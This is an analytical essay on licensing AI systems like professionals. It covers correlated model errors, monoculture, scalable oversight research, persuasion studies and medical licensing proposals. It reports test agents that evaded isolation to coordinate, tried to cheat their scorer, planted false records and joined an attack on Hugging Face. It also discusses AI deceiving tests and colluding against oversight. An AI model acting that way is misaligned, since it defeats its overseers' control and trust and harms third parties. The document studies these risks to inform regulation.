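Separately written programs share fewer failures than identical copies do, but they don't fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defense program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Forty-eight AI-written programs passed a 200-case entry test and then ran on a million random cases. At least two programs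 failed on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous.

Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in a million cases, while groups of three programs that used the majority answer failed 131 times on average, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged less than one failure in a million cases. Three copies of one program would have gained nothing from voting, because they would always have given the same answer.

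### Errors that different models share

A regulator might therefore require the checker to be a different model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same errors. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random guessing would give 33 percent. On another with 349 models, such pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

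Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others. Each grader inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models made the panel worth more independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges' vote on the same questions (91.5 against 93.3 percent), so independence is useful only if the extra judges are accurate enough.

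Part of the measured correlation may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong on the same question. Some wrong answers also tempt people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how they assume independent models would behave and on which models and questions they include. These objections make the exact figures doubtful, but they don't show that consensus is reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

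The correlation also matters if airlines divide the 10,000 planes between two models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden defect. If the defects are independent, the chance that both models are defective is 1 in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.4, which Begin and colleagues found between different small models, that chance is about 1 in 25,000. Nobody knows whether hidden defects are as strongly correlated as answers to test questions, so a regulator couldn't safely assume either figure.

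### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem in hiring and lending called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each person it replaces and no unexpected shock occurs.

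For example, suppose two employers, choosing in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. An employer's own ranking puts the outstanding applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. For an algorithm, the figures are 65, 20 and 15 percent. If both employers use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants, so one of them gets her 85 percent of the time. If each makes its own ranking, the second employer is more likely to correct the first one's mistake, and one of them gets her 88 percent of the time. Yet each employer is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other does.

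By the same logic, a medical board could correctly find that an AI system diagnoses better than the average doctor and still leave some patients worse off by licensing it everywhere. A patient who went to another hospital for a second opinion might get the same model's opinion again.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied whether systems that share training data or a pretrained model repeatedly fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each fail 10 percent of people independently, all three will fail 0.1 percent. If the three are identical, all three will fail the same 10 percent, and the ratio is 100. In their experiments, sharing training data usually raised the ratio. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects,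 and in image tasks the ratio was lower than when each system was trained from scratch.

Raghavan later questioned how bad monoculture is. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed, because the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that several algorithms contain more information than one of equal quality, but note that a developer could combine them into a single better algorithm, if that proves practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. These are good answers for hiring, but the argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to medicine or aviation, where a shared mistake can increase total deaths.

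### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Copies of a model can also work together. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability by launching tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

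Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. They divided up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active, and others delegated parts of theirs. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records that agents had planted, all of them small-scale.

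In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to one unreleased model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cooperation was largely between copies of one model. The test ran with reduced safeguards, and nobody had certified these agents to do real work. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, which shows that copies in different situations can behave differently.

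Licensed professionals sometimes conspire too, but a large conspiracy among them is hard to keep secret. If each of 700 surgeons had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 1 in 1,100. If 700 copies of a model would either all report it or all stay silent, with a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reported it would be 99 percent. Real copies fall between these two cases, but an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade many others.

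Copies of a model may act alike without communicating. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when differing brought higher payoffs, whereas people in the same position learned to differ.

The investigators couldn't read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They didn't notice it lying, but *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they weren't confident they would have caught a lie.

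An examiner who tested one copy at a time could miss conduct like this. Reactor operators take part of their examination as a crew, and a certifier could put many copies in a simulated workplace to see what they do together. But a reactor crew is only a few people, and a group of 1,200 agents may do things that five would not.

### What copying makes easier

When examiners test a model on a million realistic cases, the result applies to every copy. Getting equally strong evidence about each of 10,000 pilots would take 10 billion cases. Large tests also find faults that ordinary examinations miss. For example, a program with the average failure rate in Ron and colleagues' experiment would have had about a 93 percent chance of passing the 200-case entry test. The evidence is only this strong if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

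A developer that hosts a model can also correct every copy at once, much as Waymo updated its whole recalled fleet within weeks. A medical board that discovers a common mistake has to persuade thousands of doctors to change their habits. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single shared algorithm can make a fault easier to find, because investigators don't have to separate the effects of many algorithms.

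How much this helps depends on the fault. Suppose 10,000 copies of a medical model each handle 100 patients a day, or a million in all.

| Fault | When doctors notice | Patients harmed before a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately harms 1 patient in 100,000 | The same day, with a correction a day later | About 20 |
| Harms 1 patient in 100,000, but the harm shows after five years | After five years | About 18,000 |
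| Makes every copy give a dangerous order in response to one event | When it happens | Up to 10,000 at once |

For the fault in the top row, certification could work better for the model than for people. A doctor with the same fault who saw 100 patients a day would harm someone about once every three years and might never notice a pattern. If 10,000 doctors had learned the mistake from one textbook, together they would harm as many patients a day as the model, but perhaps nobody would connect the cases. With the model, one hospital's report could protect patients everywhere if the developer investigates and the harm isn't permanent.

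In the other two rows, the correction comes too late. A very rare fault can also escape both the examination and early use. A fault that occurs once in 10 million cases has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million-case test. At a million patients a day, it would occur about every ten days, which is tolerable for a billing error but not for a disaster.

Correcting every copy also doesn't guarantee that the correction works. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI took a compromised system offline and rebuilt it in early July, after agents had used it to leave notes for one another. Within days, the agents found another way to communicate. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI promised tighter isolation and more monitoring after the attack.

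A regulator could include a maximum number of copies in a model's scope of practice. The developer might start with 100 copies and apply for more as their record grew. This would limit the damage from an unexpected fault and give slow harms more time to appear, but a smaller fleet would reveal common faults more slowly. A good record with 100 copies would also be weak evidence of how 100,000 would behave if they could communicate, so the regulator would need new tests at each increase.

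## Examiners less capable than the candidate

People often judge others who are better at the work than they are. A track coach can time a runner she could never keep up with, and a patient can tell whether an operation has fixed his knee. Most members of a state medical board couldn't remove a brain tumor, but the board licenses surgeons who can. So regulators might be able to certify an AI system more capable than they are, if the methods used to judge more skilled people also work on it.

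### How people certify their betters

People have at least four ways to do this. They can look at outcomes, compare what rival experts say, rely on experts who vouch for one another, or verify work that they couldn't have produced themselves. Mathematics has striking examples of such verification. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

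He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors, but a patient schoolchild can check them by multiplying.

Most expert work is harder to check. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

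The experts' arguments are difficult for a novice to use, because the novice can't tell whether most of the premises are true. A novice might still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much less reliable signs, since a skilled debater or a coached witness can have both without knowing more.

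Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, even if nobody else understands the method. Novices can verify a few experts this way and then give some credit to the people those experts train and recommend. Medical licensing relies heavily on this kind of chain.

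The chain is weaker if the experts share an interest. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

Agreement between experts can also be worth less than it seems. Suppose that expert X endorses a claim H, and then expert Y does too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that H is true are multiplied by

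[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)].

Suppose two experts each endorse 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If they judge independently and both endorse a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16. If the second expert repeats whatever the first says, the odds rise only by a factor of 4, because the second endorsement adds no evidence. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts isn't true in general. But Goldman illustrates the principle with the extreme case of a guru and his followers, and a regulator who asked ten copies of a model to vouch for an eleventh would be close to that case.

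### When the buyer never learns the quality

Track records are useful only if somebody eventually finds out whether the expert was right. Economists distinguish goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In 1973, Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* added credence goods, such as repairs, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards.

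*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller can exploit a customer who knows less than the seller does. A mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one (overcharging). A driver whose car won't start will notice undertreatment. If the car runs, the driver can't tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

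Some rules limit these abuses without making the customer an expert. A driver who asks for the old part can check that the mechanic replaced it. A warranty discourages undertreatment, and separating doctors from pharmacies removes a reason to prescribe too many drugs. Prices can also help, because a garage that makes $50 on both small and large repairs gains nothing by recommending the wrong one.

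In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a market can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper to have one expert do both the diagnosis and the repair, and if customers can either verify which service they received or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. In a later laboratory experiment with Sutter, however, liability made a large difference and verifiability made little. This is a reason to doubt that a regulator could rely on a complete log of an AI system's actions if nobody can tell which actions were needed.

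Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, measured the problem among licensed professionals. They sent one test patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. He had slight decay confined to the enamel of one tooth and didn't need a filling, according to both the Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty dentists (28 percent) recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

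Dentists who could see the patient sooner were more likely to recommend treatment, which suggests that some were filling empty appointments. On some visits the patient said he had sent his X-ray to a website for another opinion, but this made no significant difference. Honest error may explain some of the recommendations, and the study used only one patient with one condition. Even so, these were practicing dentists, and a real patient would probably have believed that the fillings were necessary.

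If that patient had seen two of these dentists, chosen at random, the dentists would have disagreed about 40 percent of the time, and both would have recommended treatment about 8 percent of the time. A second opinion would often have revealed a problem, but the patient would have had to decide which dentist to believe.

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, this training can favor answers that please people over answers that help them. Certifying a system on similar ratings would repeat the mistake.

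### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares people who train a very capable AI system to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company. The child has no trusted adult to turn to and must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make.

Cotra imagines three kinds of applicant. Saints want to help the child, sycophants want to please the child in the short term, and schemers want the company for their own purposes. The child could ask applicants to explain their plans, but would choose the plan that sounded best to an eight-year-old. Choosing whoever made the same decisions as the child would ruin the company. The child could also let each applicant run the company for a trial period, but sycophants and schemers would both make sure the trial looked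 good.

An adult who knows nothing about medicine can inherit a hospital and still hire a competent director, because the adult has checks that the child lacks:

| Check | Adult hiring a hospital director | The eight-year-old | Examiner of a more capable AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Results at the director's last hospital | Whatever the new hire chooses to report | Clear for short tasks, slow for others |
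| Rival experts | Candidates and consultants who criticize one another | Arguments too hard to follow | Other models, which may share the same errors |
| Peers | References from people with reputations to protect | No trusted adult | No equally capable system that people already trust |
| Verification | Auditors who examine the accounts | Simple facts | Proofs, calculations and some computer programs |

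The analogy exaggerates the examiner's disadvantage in some respects. Regulators can employ thousands of specialists, and they can run an AI system through the same test repeatedly, which no child can do with a job applicant. They can also keep the system from controlling the records of its work. But the analogy does show how hard it is to design a test for someone who understands the subject much better than the examiner.

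In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons why safety tests might mislead people. He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who passed drug tests for years while doping, because an AI system might also learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. He names another after King Lear, who gave his kingdom to daughters who flattered him until they had it. An AI system might likewise behave well only until people can no longer correct it.

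The other two problems concern increases in ability. Researchers test drugs on mice, but the results don't always carry over to people, and we may likewise learn little about more capable AI systems by testing today's. Karnofsky compares the arrival of systems far beyond human ability to first contact with extraterrestrials, which nobody can practice for. Medical boards have long dealt with candidates who hide things or change once they have power, but they have never had to worry that next year's surgeons would be far more capable than any before them.

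Karnofsky is more hopeful in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. The child might limit the new hire's authority, or have the applicants evaluate one another, so the child would only need to verify basic facts. Researchers are trying to turn the second idea into a working method.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems reliably. Debate is one of the best known. In a simple version:

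1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two copies of a strong model each argue for a different answer.
3. They take turns presenting evidence and attacking each other's arguments.
4. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks an answer.

Developers who use debates for training reward the model that wins. They hope lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that honest arguments usually win. If so, the judge only needs to follow the debate, not solve the problem.

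Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after a debate and 60 percent without one. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76 and 48 percent. These are large improvements, but the judges mainly lacked information, which a genuine quotation can supply more easily than it can supply ability.

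Kenton and colleagues extended the test the same year to subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when they couldn't see the text they were asked about. Debate had mixed results against judges answering alone when the judges had the same information as the debaters but were weaker models, which is closer to the position of an examiner less capable than the candidate.

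Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied another method in 2023, called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They hoped that the strong model would learn what the task was without copying the mistakes. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

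(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scored 60 percent, and the strong model scored 90 percent when trained on correct labels and 75 percent when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model would have recovered half the gap. With an adjustment that encouraged the strong model to rely on its own confident answers, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. But strong models typically recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task more like judging good conduct. Calculating these shares also required the correct answers, which an examiner of a superhuman system might not have.

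Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined what happens as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is E_H and the overseer's is E_G, the overseer wins with probability

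1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then related skill at each game to a model's general rating, based on people's preferences between chatbots. From this they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
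| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimated rates fall further for stronger systems. Even the debate figure is unimpressive, since a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time in a single debate.

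These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. The chain resembles experts vouching for their successors, but every check must succeed. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the rules favor neither side. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, a single overseer succeeds 9.1 percent of the time. With one intermediate model, each check succeeds 24 percent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 5.8 percent of the time. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single check succeeds 50 percent of the time, a chain of two checks 58 percent, and a chain of four 52 percent. Intermediate overseers therefore help only when the game favors the overseer, and adding too many lowers the chance of success.

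In the debate games, greater ability helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage, which is encouraging for oversight. In the coding game, ability helped the attacker more. This is less alarming than it looks, because the stronger attackers mostly wrote more backdoors that worked, not ones that were harder to spot. All of these were simplified games between models that are now out of date, so the percentages are not reliable forecasts of real oversight.

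Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that debate fails if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, so an examiner can't assume that two copies of a model will remain opponents. Replacing a weak human judge with several strong models might not help, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models tend to make the same mistakes when judging answers.

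### A candidate that can out-argue its examiners

Debate relies on judges responding to good arguments more than to persuasive ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI systems are when nobody argues against them. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

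The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed participants' opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI system gave an average of 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

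The AI systems' advantage seems to come largely from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. An AI system held to roughly human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

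An examiner who questioned an AI system by text would be in a similar position, with some important differences. The participants gave opinions on policy, where there may be no correct answer, and had no opponent to point out errors and no reason to check facts. An examiner could take all day and check the answers in a library. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, but that would be too late for an examiner who had already certified the system.

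Examiners could limit how much a candidate writes and how quickly it replies, which requires almost no resources. But an AI system restricted in this way was still as persuasive as elite debaters, so examiners would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the candidate's explanations.

Even without conversation, a candidate can exploit an examiner's mistakes. Suppose an examiner wrongly approves 5 percent of bad answers. If a system could generate 100 bad answers and predict which ones the examiner would approve, it would find at least one that gets approved about 99 percent of the time, assuming the examiner's mistakes are independent. Training can exploit the same mistakes even if the system isn't trying to, because it reinforces the answers the examiner approves. An error rate measured on ordinary answers can therefore greatly understate how easily a capable system could get a bad answer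 approved.

### Mathematical proofs and research projects

A formal proof gives examiners evidence that persuasion can't change. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can verify that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result of this check doesn't depend on whether the author is honest or whether anyone could have found the proof without AI.

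People must still confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, since a slightly wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. They must also check that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't, and Lean can help by listing the axioms it uses. A statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a mathematician may be able to certify a result without following the proof.

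OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Experts will have to check those results by reading them, which can be very slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years of work, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but couldn't check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which was completed in 2014. An AI system that can produce manuscripts faster than people can read them will need to produce formal proofs too, or most of its results will have to wait to be checked.

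AI-run research projects are harder to judge, because no program can determine whether a project has answered its question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

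Two projects are very little evidence about how well AI systems do research, but the study shows how much a good examination can require of its examiners. The examiners here were probably the best possible judges, since they had already worked on the same questions. Someone who knew less might have seen working code and a finished paper and passed both projects. When research goes beyond what people have done, no examiner will have already worked on the same questions.

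### Work that a weaker examiner can certify

An examiner doesn't need to match a candidate's ability when the correct answer will soon be known. Since 1994, teams in a competition called CASP have predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its rivals in 2020. The judges couldn't have made the predictions themselves, but they only had to compare them with the measurements.

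The speed of feedback determines how quickly a track record can grow. If a system gives sound advice on 29 independent occasions, an examiner can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 10 percent of the time. A system that forecasts tomorrow's weather could reach 29 occasions in a month. One that advises a single company on five-year investments would need 145 years if the investments came one after another. A medical system could treat many patients at once, so even if each outcome took five years to appear, five years might be enough, but a developer would probably have replaced the system by then.

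When verification is expensive, examiners can also estimate how often a system makes mistakes by checking a random sample of its work. If a system produces 10,000 engineering designs and a full check of each one costs $10,000, checking them all would cost $100 million. Checking 300 at random would cost $3 million, and if all 300 were sound, the error rate would probably be below 1 percent. But if the system had sabotaged a single design, the sample would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. Spot checks can therefore reasonably certify competence when individual errors are tolerable, but they cannot reliably rule out a rare act that could do enormous damage.

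With other work, people can see the outcome but can't agree on what caused it. If unemployment falls after a government follows an AI system's advice on taxes, economists may argue for years about whether the advice was responsible. A regulator could ask other AI systems to settle the question, but it would then need a reason to trust those systems on economic policy.

Certification by weaker examiners is least defensible for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving an AI system control over a country's weapons. Good conduct in smaller tasks is only indirect evidence of how the system would behave with that control, and the examiners must decide before they can see the outcome. They would have to rely mostly on arguments, including the candidate's own, but participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

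## Attempts to license AI systems as practitioners

Most people who have drafted licenses for AI systems started with work that a human examiner can still judge, such as flying a reconnaissance drone or renewing a prescription. Some schemes copy the professions' examinations and supervised practice, while others copy only the penalty for practicing without a license.

### A license for military machines

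In 2016, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that advises the Pentagon, published a licensing scheme by Tate and colleagues. Under the scheme, a developer earns a license by justifying claims about the system one at a time. One claim might be that a drone will not crash into obstacles, supported by a narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight. For each claim, the developer presents a dependability case, which consists of the claim, the evidence, and an argument connecting them. The evidence can include proofs about the software, test results, the system's record in similar conditions, and the developer's own track record.

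Testers also need a standard for judging the machine's behavior. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle, and compare its three parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. Engineers would write as much of the oracle as they can in software, and human experts would do the rest of the judging.

A license first covers a narrow set of missions and conditions. If the machine is useful within those limits, the military can start using it, and its record in the field becomes evidence for a broader license. A system that keeps learning can be retested on a schedule or when monitors detect its decisions departing from the standard. If it does worse, the military can narrow the license or reset the system to its original state.

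A machine can also monitor itself, but Tate and colleagues warn that someone must then check the monitor. Engineers on the Boeing 787 built a test for misaligned transponder data into the software that handled such errors. Nobody measured how well that software worked, so the developers didn't know how often the errors occurred or how long the system took to recover.

This framework requires much more engineering evidence than any medical board requires of a surgeon, which makes sense if examiners can't assume that a machine resembles a person. But it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and it depends on tools that didn't exist in 2016. Developers would have to write far more complete requirements than engineers usually do, and any later change to those requirements could invalidate the arguments behind a license.

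### Board examinations and residencies for AI

The fullest proposal for medicine is by Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device, and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A general-purpose model can interpret lab results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions, so Bressman and colleagues would license it more as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces their plan:

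1. The AI system passes "national board examinations" for each competency it claims.
2. It completes a supervised pilot, or residency, in nationally accredited health systems.
3. It receives a license that lists its approved functions, the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow locally, and can switch the system off if its results are poor.
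5. Every year the system takes updated tests, and a board reviews its clinical performance.
6. A digital licensing board handles complaints. It can put the system on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the license, and it keeps a public database of disciplined models.

Ideally a new federal board would run the scheme. The FDA could still assess systems before release, so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

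The plan copies most features of a medical career, but some of them fit AI awkwardly. The developer would get the license for the base model (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*). But Penn LDI notes that one company may build the model, another may fine-tune it and others may add plug-ins. A hospital could therefore be using something quite different from what the examiners tested, and would have to catch the difference in its own review. Annual tests are also infrequent for products that developers may update several times a year.

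The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system's mistakes under a restricted license or on riskier functions. The developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy, for instance on low-risk functions. This would give developers a reason to be careful before they seek independence for a system, but also a financial reason to keep a doctor nominally in charge, even if that doctor is too busy to check much of its work.

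Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" in an editorial published with it, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They liked its flexibility and thought some of the models' errors resemble human lapses of knowledge or judgment. But they doubted whether anyone could assemble a board with enough expertise in medical AI, and thought it remained unclear who should be responsible for the models' errors.

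### A federal office of clinical AI oversight

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel called on Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the health department. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certificates would bind the states. Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the USMLE licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a license for that setting, renewable every year or two. The license might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

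The examination would probably exclude few leading models, because they already score very highly on such exams. Even Bressman, who supports licensing, says in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants tests for faults such as invented facts, flattery and unpredictable answers. Under either plan, most of the useful evidence would therefore come from supervised practice.

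The legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed clinicians have little time for careful oversight, particularly where money is short, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The rural clinic in Bergman's example is likely to have this problem. Price wants regulators to eventually evaluate AI systems as independent tools that work without constant oversight.

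Chevon Rariy, who advises the FDA on digital health, made a similar point about another licensing proposal, by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, quotes her as saying that it isn't realistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output. The proposal also includes examinations, a residency and recertification. Google has an interest in how regulators treat medical AI.

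Other critics object to keeping doctors in charge. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should only support doctors' decisions. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an article posted by the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, rejects this view for the cognitive parts of medicine. If the article is right, permanently requiring supervision could make care worse. Each kind of work would need its own evidence, and supervised pilot programs are one way to get it.

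### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further than these proposals by letting AI systems do some of the work. In January 2026 it made an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. Utah waived its own legal requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

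Doctronic's pilot in Utah covered 190 common drugs at launch and excluded pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system checks the patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions, then either proposes a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can't change a dose. Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to a physician's standard.

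In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, according to Becker's Hospital Review, or the first 250 patients, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits. In the second phase, which Healthesystems says covers the next 1,000 patients, doctors review each decision afterwards.

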